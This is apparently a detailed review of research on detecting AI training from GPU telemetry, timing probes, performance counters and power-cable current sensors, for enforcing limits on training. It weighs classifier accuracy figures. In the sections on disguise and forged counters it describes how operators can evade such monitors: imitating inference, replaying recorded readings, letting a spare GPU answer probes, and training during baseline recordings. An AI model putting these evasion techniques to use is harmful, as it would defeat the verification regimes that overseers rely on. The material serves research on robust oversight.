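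The closest precedent for a workload monitor on personal devices is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a driver that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, to keep the cards available for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit. By May 2022, miners had software that restored full speed, and that September Ethereum stopped using mining.

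Training would be harder to recognise than Ethereum mining. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same formula, because the network rejected any other result. Someone training a neural network can choose its design, its size, the number format and the number of examples in each step, and each choice changes the trace.

### Where the signatures overlap

Prefill is the closest match to training because it consists of forward passes through the same kind of network. On an ordinary server, the decode phases between bursts of prefill distinguish inference from training. Some operators now assign the two phases to separate chips, as Wang and colleagues did in one set of tests on H200s. A chip that only does prefill can stay compute-bound for as long as prompts keep coming, with tensor units busy and power high. It doesn't run the longer backward pass or the update, so a monitor would have to look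 for those to identify training. Memory use may not distinguish training from inference either. Training with Adam needs about 16 bytes per parameter and inference only 2, but serving software commonly reserves most of the memory in advance to cache users' text, so training and inference chips can both report nearly full memory.

A regular rhythm isn't enough to identify training either. Bulk inference and simulations can also repeat every second or two, and training has no characteristic frequency. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats the length of a step as nearly constant within a run but different between runs, depending on the model, the batch size and the hardware. Simulations that rely on matrix multiplication are even harder to distinguish from training, because they can combine a regular rhythm with busy tensor units. Double-precision activity would identify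 many of them, but not those that use lower precision for speed.

Games are moving towards neural networks too. Nvidia stated in March 2026 that its DLSS 4.5 software used AI to draw 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen. DLSS 5 also runs each frame through a model that adds realistic light and materials. PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 can look good, but slashing fps by up to 73%* (2026) reports that it cut frame rates by up to 73 per cent on a computer with an RTX 5080. At the largest drop, each frame takes 3.7 times as long, and the model would account for nearly three quarters of the GPU's time if it caused the whole delay. TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* describes a newer version that runs almost twice as fast, but this version would still take up more than half of the GPU's time in the same game.

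Such a game spends most of its computing time on inference, and it may also run the card at its limits. Tom's Hardware's *We explored early DLSS 5 performance with community mods* reports that the power connector may limit the software's performance on an RTX 5090. A rule that flagged home computers for heavy use of tensor units at high power would flag these players. To avoid this, the monitor would need to look for graphics activity and a cycle that matches the frame rate.

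Training can also run without its usual pulses. Large power swings can damage grid equipment, so operators have good reason to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a training cluster where smoothing software removed the pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent. A flat power trace from a large facility is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training there, even if the operator is not trying to hide anything.

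### What early classifiers could tell apart

Computer centres began to study these patterns for purposes such as scheduling jobs and finding wasted capacity. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released records of more than a million jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including GPU readings taken every 100 milliseconds. The intended uses of the data included detecting violations of the centre's rules.

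A year later, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned part of the collection into a public contest to identify neural networks from about 60 seconds of data. The team ran 3,430 jobs with 26 types of network and recorded seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best entry reduced each recording to 28 numbers describing how much the readings varied and how they moved together, then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It named the right network 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing.

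That score may be somewhat inflated. The jobs produced more than 18,000 recordings because many ran on several GPUs, and the task is easier if recordings from the same job appear in both the training and test data.

The 93 per cent also applies only to recordings from the middle of a job, and the best result on the first 60 seconds was 83 per cent. Tang and colleagues suspected that all jobs look much alike while they load and prepare data. Later traces from Wang and colleagues support this, since fine-tuning and inference both began with the same two plateaus in power. A monitor would therefore do better to ignore the first minute of a job.

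The contest showed that coarse readings contain a surprising amount of detail about cooperative workloads. However, every labelled job was a neural network in training, so a classifier could score 93 per cent without having to distinguish training from a game, a simulation or a chatbot.

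## Choosing where to measure

The readings in the MIT contest came from the computer centre's own machines, and nobody had a reason to falsify them. A verifier who distrusts the operator must also consider who could alter a reading before it arrives. The verifier can measure in many places, from the program's code to the cables that leave the building.

### Reading the code

The most direct approach is to read the program. An ordinary training script calls well-known library functions for the backward pass and the optimizer update, so a simple text search would find most training by people who aren't hiding it. Someone who is hiding it can rewrite the program, and the inspector then has to work out what unfamiliar code does.

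No method can distinguish AI training from other computation for every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that if some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem strictly covers a program's results, and training is a way of reaching results, but similar reasoning applies. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for training. They could take a program that searches the whole numbers for one with a certain property, and add an instruction to train a small network if the search succeeds. This program trains only if such a number exists, so the checker could be used to determine in advance whether any search of this kind succeeds. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can determine this for all such searches.

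Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, made a related argument in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He argued that engineers can build a computer that runs any program, but they don't know how to build one that runs every program except a forbidden one. The closest they can get is an ordinary computer with spyware that watches what the owner runs and interferes with anything forbidden. Doctorow's main example was copyright, but a ban on training would face the same difficulty.

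One reply is that monitoring a workload is easier than building a perfect checker. A monitor only has to classify what a chip did in the last few seconds, rather than predict everything a program might ever do. It can rely on good statistical guesses that are sometimes wrong, as spam filters and virus scanners do.

This reply works well when nobody is hiding anything. But an error rate describes a monitor's performance on a sample of programs, and an operator can choose a program unlike any in the sample. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built was right 98.2 per cent of the time on their whole collection, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads it had not seen before. However, disguising a program may make it run much more slowly, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out, and a large enough slowdown could deter training almost as well as detection would.

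The reply also does not address Doctorow's point about spyware. Even a very accurate monitor on a home computer would have to resist removal by the computer's owner.

Reading code is more acceptable in a data centre, but still difficult. Baker and colleagues think security features built into AI chips could offer the most transparency, for instance by logging the chips' activities for confidential analysis. But they list checking a workload's code as an open research problem, because the operator may have obscured it. Chips without adequate security might also need replacing.

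### What the other readings offer

The table compares code inspection with seven alternatives. "Operator" here means someone who controls the whole machine, such as a data-centre company or the owner of a home computer.

| Where to measure | What it reveals | Who controls the reading | Overhead | Intrusion on privacy | Use on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code and memory | The computation itself, if the inspector can interpret it | Operator, unless secure hardware prevents it | Low for code, higher for copies of memory | Very high: exposes code, data and models | Possible, but means searching private files |
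| Driver and operating-system records | Which programs use the GPU, and when | Operator | Very low | High: shows what a person runs | Easy to collect and easy to falsify |
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use and clock speed | Operator | Negligible | Moderate: shows patterns of use | Easy to collect, but the owner can interfere |
| Performance counters | Operations performed and bytes moved | Operator | Severe if continuous | Moderate: can reveal a model's dimensions | Possible in short samples |
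| Timing probes | How busy the chip or its memory is | Verifier times the answer, operator's chip produces it | Extra computation or a large share of memory | Low | Possible, but would disrupt games |
| Supply current | Fast changes in one chip's power | Verifier, if the sensor is secure | None on the chip | Moderate: can leak a model's design | Needs a sensor inside the case |
| Building power | The combined load of all equipment | Verifier or electricity company | None on the chip | Low for a data centre, high for a home | Weak, because appliances add to the load |
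| Network traffic | Data passing between chips or leaving the site | Verifier, if the taps are secure | Low for passive taps | High if the verifier can read the contents | Weak, because one card can train offline |

Driver and operating-system records are the easiest to collect. Windows already shows how much each program uses the GPU. But a program's name is weak evidence of what it does, since anyone can rename a file. Telemetry tracks physical activity instead, and Rahman and Tajdari read it once a second without measurably slowing the workload.

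### Performance counters

Performance counters are circuits inside a chip that count events, such as arithmetic operations or bytes fetched from memory. Profiling software can report these counts separately for each kernel, a small program that the GPU runs as one piece of work. These records are far more detailed than telemetry and would have separate entries even for the optimizer update, which is too brief to show up in most telemetry.

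*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used these counters to check claims about a model during inference. The amount of arithmetic and data in each matrix multiplication depends on the model's dimensions, so the counts limit how large or small the model can be. The software, in sept-usc's *Wave* repository, looks for model dimensions that fit the counts but contradict the claim, and the claim fails if it finds any.

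One test checks whether a cloud customer who paid for a large model is getting a smaller one. The software should accept a claimed minimum size of 0.75 times the model's true size and reject one of 1.25 times. In a second test, an operator understates a model's size and, in 13 of the 14 cases, breaks up its calculations to support the claim. The hardware included the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080 gaming cards as well as the H100, so the method does not depend on data-centre chips.

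Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. They rightly warn against comparing this figure with their own result, because Wave distinguishes between kinds of inference, whereas their classifier separates training from other work.

They also report that the profiler, Nvidia's Nsight Compute, added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, and a game running at 60 frames per second would drop to between one and five. Nvidia designed Nsight Compute for finding faults in GPU programs, not for constant use.

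Profiling brief random samples would slow the work much less. Profiling a thousandth of the work would add 1.2 to 5.3 per cent to the total time. If a chip spent a tenth of its time training, 44 independent samples would have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching it training at least once. The monitor would still have to recognise training in the sample, which Wave's tests don't cover.

An inspector could try to recognize a workload by comparing the counts with a trusted record of permitted work. However, *ShadowScope* (2025), a study of attacks on GPU programs, reports that the same program produces somewhat different readings from run to run, which makes the record a less stable reference and causes false alarms.

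### Timing probes

A verifier who trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it can still give the chip a problem and time the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested four such probes:

- A guessing puzzle makes the chip search by trial and error, as in cryptocurrency mining. The formula needs a lot of memory, so the puzzle competes for memory as well as arithmetic units.
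- A chain of squarings keeps the general arithmetic units busy for a predictable time, because each step needs the previous result.
- A matrix puzzle multiplies tables with 32,768 rows and columns, using the tensor units.
- A memory check stores a large block of random data on the GPU and later demands a calculation that uses it.

Every problem contains a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from preparing answers in advance.

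A single late answer to the guessing puzzle is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the standard deviation of the solving time equals its average. Averaging *n* answers reduces the relative error to about 1/√*n*, so a verifier would need about 400 answers for a 10 per cent slowdown to stand out by two standard errors. The time to complete the chain of squarings varies much less.

Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside language models of different sizes. On a T4, an older data-centre card, a 1.1-billion-parameter model delayed the guessing puzzle moderately, and a 7-billion-parameter model delayed it more. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzle more.

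The memory check detects an operator who moves the random data off the GPU to make room for a model. The GPU then has to fetch the data over a slower connection, which adds a delay roughly equal to the amount of data divided by the connection's speed. With a 60-gigabyte block of random data on an H100, the added delay was more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model could not fit beside the block, so some of the data spilled into the computer's main memory and the answers came noticeably later.

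The memory check also disturbed other work least. In a ten-minute test, the other probes ran continuously, drew extra power and slowed the language model. The memory check ran only at random moments and had almost no effect on the model's speed, but its block filled three quarters of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

The competing workload in these experiments was always inference, so the results show that probes can reveal a busy chip, but not that probes can distinguish training from a game or a chatbot. Monfared and colleagues also set no alarm thresholds, so they report no detection or false-positive rates.

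The memory check might work better as a restriction. A 60-gigabyte block leaves 20 gigabytes free on an H100. Ignoring intermediate results, that is enough to train a model with about 1.25 billion parameters using Adam, at 16 bytes per parameter, or to run a finished model with 10 billion, at 2 bytes per parameter. The restriction would be much weaker in a cluster, where the operator can divide a network among many chips, and it would take away memory that honest companies use to serve customers.

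An operator could also have another chip answer the probes. To make this harder, Monfared and colleagues chose problems that suit GPUs and proposed a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between GPU models. The fingerprint can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They consider that acceptable, but it leaves a serious gap in a ban on training, because a spare GPU could answer the probes while the original trains.

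### Readings from inside the machine

Whether a verifier can trust internal readings depends on who might be hiding something. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud tenant, who controls only the programs on a rented machine, and a hardware operator, who controls all the software on the machine. A cloud company can read telemetry from a layer beneath the tenant's programs, so the tenant can change the workload but not the telemetry readings, while a hardware operator can change both.

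Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware prevents its operator from disabling or altering telemetry readings and from sending the monitor fake ones, so that the telemetry can serve as evidence against the operator. According to Monfared and colleagues, current commercial GPUs lack trustworthy mechanisms for monitoring use, and even the H100 has no sealed log. Someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

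A monitor could run in the protected areas that some processors use to shield a program from the rest of the computer. But researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's versions, and Nvidia says its version isn't meant to resist advanced physical attacks.

The owner of a home computer is a hardware operator too, which is why miners were able to defeat Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining.

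Readings that no one has falsified can also be inaccurate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia states an accuracy of plus or minus 5 per cent only for power readings on its Fermi and Kepler chips, which date from the early 2010s. Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the A100.

A verifier can use an external meter to check the power a graphics card reports. Rahman and Tajdari compared an RTX 5080's power readings with those of a smart plug during 49 workloads on a desktop computer, aligning the two sets of readings to within half a second. If a card reported 50 watts while the computer drew 500, the verifier would have reason to suspect the report. But the plug measures the whole computer, so small discrepancies would prove little. An owner could also avoid the meter by plugging the computer in elsewhere.

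### Readings from outside

External sensors don't rely on the operator's software, but someone has to install and protect them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current inside. A verifier would need access to the machine to fit the coil, and seals or inspections to ensure that nobody moved it or rerouted the power.

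The operator can also corrupt the monitor without touching the sensor. The monitor in that study learns from a recording of permitted work, so if the operator secretly trains a network during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training.

External readings can also reveal confidential information. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Maia and colleagues (2022), who used the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable to work out the structure of a neural network. A company might therefore object even to a sensor that has no access to its code.

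A whole-building meter needs less access, but it combines the loads of many machines. Network taps can show more about what those machines do together. Baker and colleagues describe taps that would intercept data passing between chips and check it against the operator's declarations. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips.

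*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing other taps at the data centre's boundary, on every wire that carries information in or out. The taps would record hashes, short codes calculated from the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and use the hashes to detect any alteration. This would make it harder to smuggle out a newly trained model, though it wouldn't identify training as it happened.

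For an agreement between rival states, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also favours equipment that verifiers could add to existing data centres. The design requires physical security. In the discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the draft, a reader objected that a government could help companies build data centres unknown to the verifier. The reply accepted the objection but treated it as a separate and largely political problem.

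Internal readings are easy to collect on home computers, but the owner controls them, and external sensors would require visits to millions of homes. Cooperative owners could still provide useful statistics. *Penrose* (2025) proposes collecting detailed performance data from GPUs in use without slowing them down or revealing which applications each person runs, and tests the idea in a simulation of 100,000 GPUs. A similar system might estimate how common training is on home computers, but the same privacy protection would prevent it from identifying who was training.

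## Classifying from the chip's own counters

A chip's own readings are enough to recognise most training if nobody can tamper with them. The main evidence is a June 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would need such a monitor, and Tajdari works at the University of Virginia. Three of the nine GPU models in the study were consumer cards, so the results have some bearing on personal devices.

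### From readings to a verdict

The monitor reads nine counters once a second. They measure how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, how much data the GPU sends to and receives from the rest of the computer, the power draw, the temperature, and the clock speeds of the processor and the memory.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded these readings during 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work. The runs took about 65 hours in total, averaging less than three minutes each. A real training run lasts for days and includes checkpoints and failures that a three-minute run is unlikely to contain.

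The software turns each 30-second window into 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics for one counter, such as its average, extremes and spread. Fifteen help detect repetition by measuring how closely the load, power or memory use resembles its own value 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. Others capture any regular cycle in the power draw, compare power with load, or record how soon memory use levels off after a job starts.

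A random forest, the method that also did best in the MIT contest, then classifies the window. Each of its 400 decision trees is built from a different random sample of the examples and classifies the window through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power exceeded 300 watts. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip was training.

A simpler method, which adds up the 166 features with fixed weights, was right 89.8 per cent of the time, against 98.2 per cent for the forest. Operations per byte alone would not have been enough. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings for running finished networks on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. They chose difficult cases on purpose, so the share in a real data centre could be much lower.

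High power draw doesn't prove training, because inference can also use most of a chip's rated power. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter language model used 75 to 100 per cent of a chip's rated power during prefill, and 50 to 60 per cent during decode on the A100 and H100. But when a server handles many requests together, decode can draw about 95 per cent of the A100's rated power, according to *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026). *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) reports that image generators also draw close to the rated power.

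Rahman and Tajdari therefore recommend two forests for practical use. The first uses every feature to classify whether the chip is running a neural network. The second classifies whether the network is training, ignoring absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed and relying instead on how the readings change over time. This also makes it harder to fool by imitating the typical power draw of inference.

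Readings taken once a second show only slow changes, however. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* that the power reading on an H100 or H200 is an average over one second. A training step that repeats every 1.6 seconds is too fast for such readings to track. It would appear to repeat about every 2.7 seconds, with power swings roughly half their real size.

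The classifier may not depend much on rhythm. It was right 98.15 per cent of the time with 5-second windows, almost the same as with 30-second ones. Five readings are too few to show a cycle of several seconds, so its accuracy probably comes largely from averages and spreads. The headline figures appear to come from a single forest that used all 166 features, including absolute levels. Such a forest could score well by memorising particular jobs, without learning anything that all training has in common.

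### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Over the whole collection, the forest detected 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. These figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include at least 413 of the 421 runs of disguised training, although the paper introduces them as results without disguise.

The false alarms are harder to explain. Every disguised run was training, so all the false alarms came from undisguised work. Yet the paper also reports 100 per cent accuracy on new undisguised runs, which would mean no false alarms. Unless Rahman and Tajdari scored the two tests differently, the 98.2 per cent classifier was most likely also trained on disguised runs. Disguised training can resemble inference, so a classifier that learns to catch it may also mistake more real inference for training. A verifier who expects disguise would have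 to accept some of these false alarms.

The accuracy figures also depend on what was new to the classifier:

| What was new | What the classifier had learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | Other runs on all nine GPU models, typically including the same workload | 100% without disguise, 98.2% with disguised runs included |
| The workload | All the other undisguised workloads | 97.6% on average |
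| The GPU model | Runs on the other eight models | 100% on eight models, slightly less on the B200 |

The first test is the easiest because the classifier had usually been trained on several other runs of the program it was classifying. The paper gives the number of distinct workloads as 149, 152 or 162 in different places, so there were about nine runs of each.

The 97.6 per cent figure is a better guide to how a monitor would perform in practice, because operators run programs that no regulator has recorded. But it is an average over workloads that Rahman and Tajdari chose, many of which are similar. A monitor could be much less accurate on a program unlike any of them.

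*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* suggests why. It describes a verifier that learned only from training runs of Llama language models on a single GPU. The verifier classed training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar to the Llama runs. It placed training of ResNet-50, an image network, far from them, as it did inference. Training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The verifier had therefore learned to recognise only one kind of training, and a general monitor would need examples of many kinds.

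The GPU test is encouraging for personal devices. The study's laptop card, an RTX 4050, was the only chip of its generation. A classifier trained on this card's own runs was 95.1 per cent accurate on it, while one trained on the other eight GPU models was 100 per cent accurate. Having more examples evidently helped more than matching the hardware. Accuracy on the B200, a newer data-centre chip, was 99.8 per cent in the paper's table and 99.4 per cent in its text.

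Classifiers trained on a single GPU model worked much less well. Those trained on one data-centre model were consistently more than 90 per cent accurate on other data-centre models. Those trained on one consumer card often fell below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, which is worse than random guessing. Transfer between consumer cards was also weaker than between data-centre chips.

Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance, since a regulator could collect readings from many chip models. That is reasonable for data centres, which use relatively few kinds of chip. Homes contain dozens of kinds of graphics card, including some from AMD and Intel, but the study covers only Nvidia chips released since 2020. None of the three tests combined an unfamiliar program with an unfamiliar card, a combination that a monitor on home computers would routinely encounter.

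### The missing games

The paper lists no games among its workloads. The 185 runs of other work include 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 with the GPU idle, and 14 labeled miscellaneous. The rendering runs used software such as Blender, a 3D graphics and animation program.

Rendering in Blender is a poor substitute for a game, whose load depends on the player's actions and may include running or even training a neural network. The 3.06 per cent false-positive rate therefore can't be applied to gaming computers. Testing games would be easy, since one of the test machines was a desktop with an RTX 5080.

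Home computers also run several programs at once, and the counters measure their combined activity. Someone might play a game while a browser shows a video and a small language model answers questions. The classifier's training data might include each of these programs on its own but not the combination.

The data-centre results also have an important gap. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test multi-user inference, data processing or predictive analytics. Multi-user inference, which means serving many users at once, is the main work of a chatbot company. MIRI presents the classifier as a way to restrict training without restricting simulations, rendering or the use of finished models, so false alarms on a busy chatbot server would undermine its main purpose.

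### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari next ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on the results, producing 20 families of disguise in all. To find out how the classifier would handle a disguise that no regulator had thought of, they trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each family.

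| Round | General kind of disguise | Detection before the classifier had seen any disguise | Detection after it had learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
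| 4 | Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Studying the classifier to find its weaknesses | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads was easy to fool, and it missed one disguise completely. After training on examples of a particular disguise, it detected 100 per cent of new runs that used that disguise.

The classifier detected an average of 95.2 per cent of disguises that were not in its training data across the 18 families whose designers had not studied the classifier, and 92.2 per cent across all 20 families. A later paper, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, mistakenly gives the 20-family average as 98.2 per cent, which is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection.

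Both averages overstate the protection, because an operator can choose the disguise that works best. Detection was below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families. The lowest detection rate was 43 per cent for an opponent who had studied the classifier and 59 per cent for one who had not.

The 57 per cent of windows that the classifier missed may not be random. If they were, a monitor would still raise an alarm within minutes. But the hardest family contained only three variants, and an average of 43 per cent could mean that the classifier caught one of them nearly every time and rarely detected another. An operator who found the rarely detected variant could train for long periods without raising an alarm.

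These figures also measure only how often the classifier missed training, not how often it would have flagged honest work, because the disguised runs were all training. A classifier with a lower threshold for flagging training would score better on every family in the table, even if it raised more false alarms. Before the final test, Rahman and Tajdari added more examples of ordinary inference with language models of matching size, which would make sense if the classifier had begun to confuse inference with training.

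They describe the fifth round as "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a published reply, argues that this would be the normal situation. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the classifier before agreeing to use it, so neither would have to steal it. The reply suggests making the classifier public but keeping the timing of measurements secret.

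The reply's argument is even stronger for personal devices. If a monitor were built into millions of home computers, anyone who bought one could test disguises against the monitor in private. For home use, 43 to 87 per cent is therefore a more realistic starting point than 95.2 per cent.

Disguising a training run also slows it down, because the chip spends some of its time on work that only makes it look harmless. Rahman and Tajdari think this slowdown would make the simplest disguises uneconomic for the largest models, although they did not measure it for each disguise. According to the reply, their argument holds for operators who care about money, but someone planning a catastrophe might be willing to pay and wait. A hobbyist with a small model might also tolerate a long delay, because the electricity for a single card is cheap.

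### Several chips are harder to hide

Disguises that spread training over several GPUs worked worst. After the classifier had learned from other disguises, it detected at least 99.6 per cent of training in each of the four multi-GPU families. Exchanging gradients leaves traces on each chip even when no chip looks especially busy.

Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognise this traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. Its nine counters measure data passing over the ordinary connection to the rest of the computer but not NVLink traffic, which the paper lists among the extra signals a future monitor could use. The classifier must have detected the exchanges indirectly, perhaps from changes in power and load while chips wait for one another.

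Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. Frontier training uses thousands of chips in many machines. They think training at that scale will probably remain highly distinctive because of the communication it requires, but they have not tested this. They also wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. A skilled operator could instead rewrite the small programs that run on the chip, and nobody knows how well the classifier would work against that.

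A monitor on a home computer with one graphics card would lose the advantage of watching several chips. Rahman and Tajdari call single-GPU training "much less important", which is true for limits on frontier models, but it is nearly the only kind of training a personal device would run. Across the 14 single-GPU families whose designers had not studied the classifier, the classifier missed an average of 6.2 per cent of disguised training.

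### Energy as an "involuntary witness"

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use can reveal training whether or not the operator cooperates. They rely on the rule that training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can spread this energy over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but can't train without using it.

However, none of the nine counters measures tokens. Suppose a 700-watt chip spends one hour training and another on prefill, both at full power. It handles about three times as many tokens in the hour of prefill, but the monitor measures 0.7 kilowatt-hours each time.

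The rule also compares training with prefill (reading the input), the part of inference that uses the least energy per token. In *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured five small models that describe images on a laptop with an RTX 3070. Generating a token took 11 to 39 times as much energy as reading one. If training on a token takes three times as much energy as reading it, then generating a token takes roughly 4 to 13 times as much as training on one. The laptop handled one request at a time, which is inefficient but normal on a personal device.

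The length of the answer also affects the energy used per token. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a small language model on an H200, the total energy per generated token fell from 7.46 joules for 10-token answers to 0.72 for 512-token answers, because longer answers spread the energy used to read the prompt over more tokens. This tenfold difference, with the same model on the same chip, is much larger than the threefold difference that is supposed to reveal training.

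Training doesn't always use more power than inference. It did in the measurements from Microsoft's data centres that Rahman and Tajdari cite. But Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power of H100 machines during several jobs and used the results to simulate whole data centres for a year. The simulated centre that trained and fine-tuned models peaked at about 73 per cent of its rated power, and the one that served a chatbot peaked at 80 per cent. In the fine-tuning job, power dropped repeatedly while the GPUs waited to exchange data with one another and with the computer's main memory. The comparison depends on how efficiently each centre uses its chips, which a verifier usually won't know.

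The design of the two-forest classifier is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Rahman and Tajdari credit cumulative energy with helping to catch the hardest disguises, but the second forest, which separates training from inference, does not use absolute power. Over a window of fixed length, cumulative energy is just average power multiplied by time, so a forest that excludes one should exclude the other. It can still use changes in power, which are evidence about the rhythm of the work rather than its total energy use.

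The energy argument would be more useful to a verifier who also had a trustworthy count of the tokens a server had processed. Even without that count, energy puts an upper limit on how much training a chip could have done, but that limit doesn't show whether the chip trained at all.

### If the counters can be forged

All of these results assume the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a monitored chip would need. The monitor must read the counters through a path the operator can't alter. The chip must sign each reading, so that nobody can replace it on the way to the verifier. The machine must also check at start-up that the monitoring software is the approved version. Otherwise, the operator could install software that labels everything as inference.

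The signature also has to show when the chip took the reading. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* warns that an operator could record the counters during an authorised job and replay them while a hidden job runs. A better classifier would not detect this, because the readings would be real ones from the authorised job.

During ordinary work, Rahman and Tajdari's smart plug on the RTX 5080 desktop broadly agreed with the card's readings. When the card reported one more watt, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts on average. The plug also captured the power drawn by the rest of the computer, which the card's counters could not. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary neural-network and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises, which kept the central processor busy. The higher draw would be weaker evidence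 on a home computer, since many games keep the central processor busy too.

Rahman has since proposed not relying on the counters alone. In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the research funding website Manifund, Rahman acknowledges that flaws in Nvidia's software and in the operating system could let an operator insert false readings. The project would equip six RTX 3090 gaming cards with sensors that the computer's software does not control, including a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a coil to measure the supply current.

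## Classifying from the current a chip draws

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and identified its work from that signal alone, without the chip's own counters. On honest workloads, this was about as accurate as telemetry. Unlike telemetry, the probe produces readings that software can't forge and is fast enough to record the optimizer update.

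### A probe on the power cable

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire with no iron core. It wraps around the cable, so nobody has to cut the cable to install it. When the current changes, so does the magnetic field around the cable, which produces a small voltage in the loop. The reading goes to the verifier without passing through the operator's software, so the operator can mislead the monitor only by changing the computation or tampering with the probe.

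The probe responds only to changes in current, at frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz. Because it doesn't register steady current, it can't measure a chip's average power or total energy. A verifier therefore couldn't use it for Rahman and Tajdari's energy argument.

The probe's advantage is speed. Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million readings a second, while Rahman and Tajdari took one a second. In the earlier example of a 4-billion-parameter model, the optimizer update lasted 23 milliseconds, long enough for the probe to take about 230,000 readings.

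Reading the chip's built-in power sensor more often wouldn't supply the missing detail, because Nvidia's GPUs provide a new power value only about ten times a second (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025, *PowerSensor3*). Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the A100 and H100 measured their power only a quarter of the time. When they ran the same short program repeatedly on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

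The classifier needed far fewer readings than the original ten million a second. Variations slower than 20,000 cycles per second typically made up more than 98 per cent of the signal's power. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. At two bytes per reading, the full signal would fill 1.7 terabytes a day and the reduced one less than 7 gigabytes.

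### What the classifier learned from

The collection contains 930 honest recordings of five seconds each. Seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each ran inference and three kinds of training:

- full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on
- gradient accumulation, in which the chip works through several groups of examples before each update

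Another 25 workloads involved no AI model. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each combination ten times, which gave 510 recordings of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work. They reloaded the model for every AI recording so that traces of earlier jobs wouldn't affect the result.

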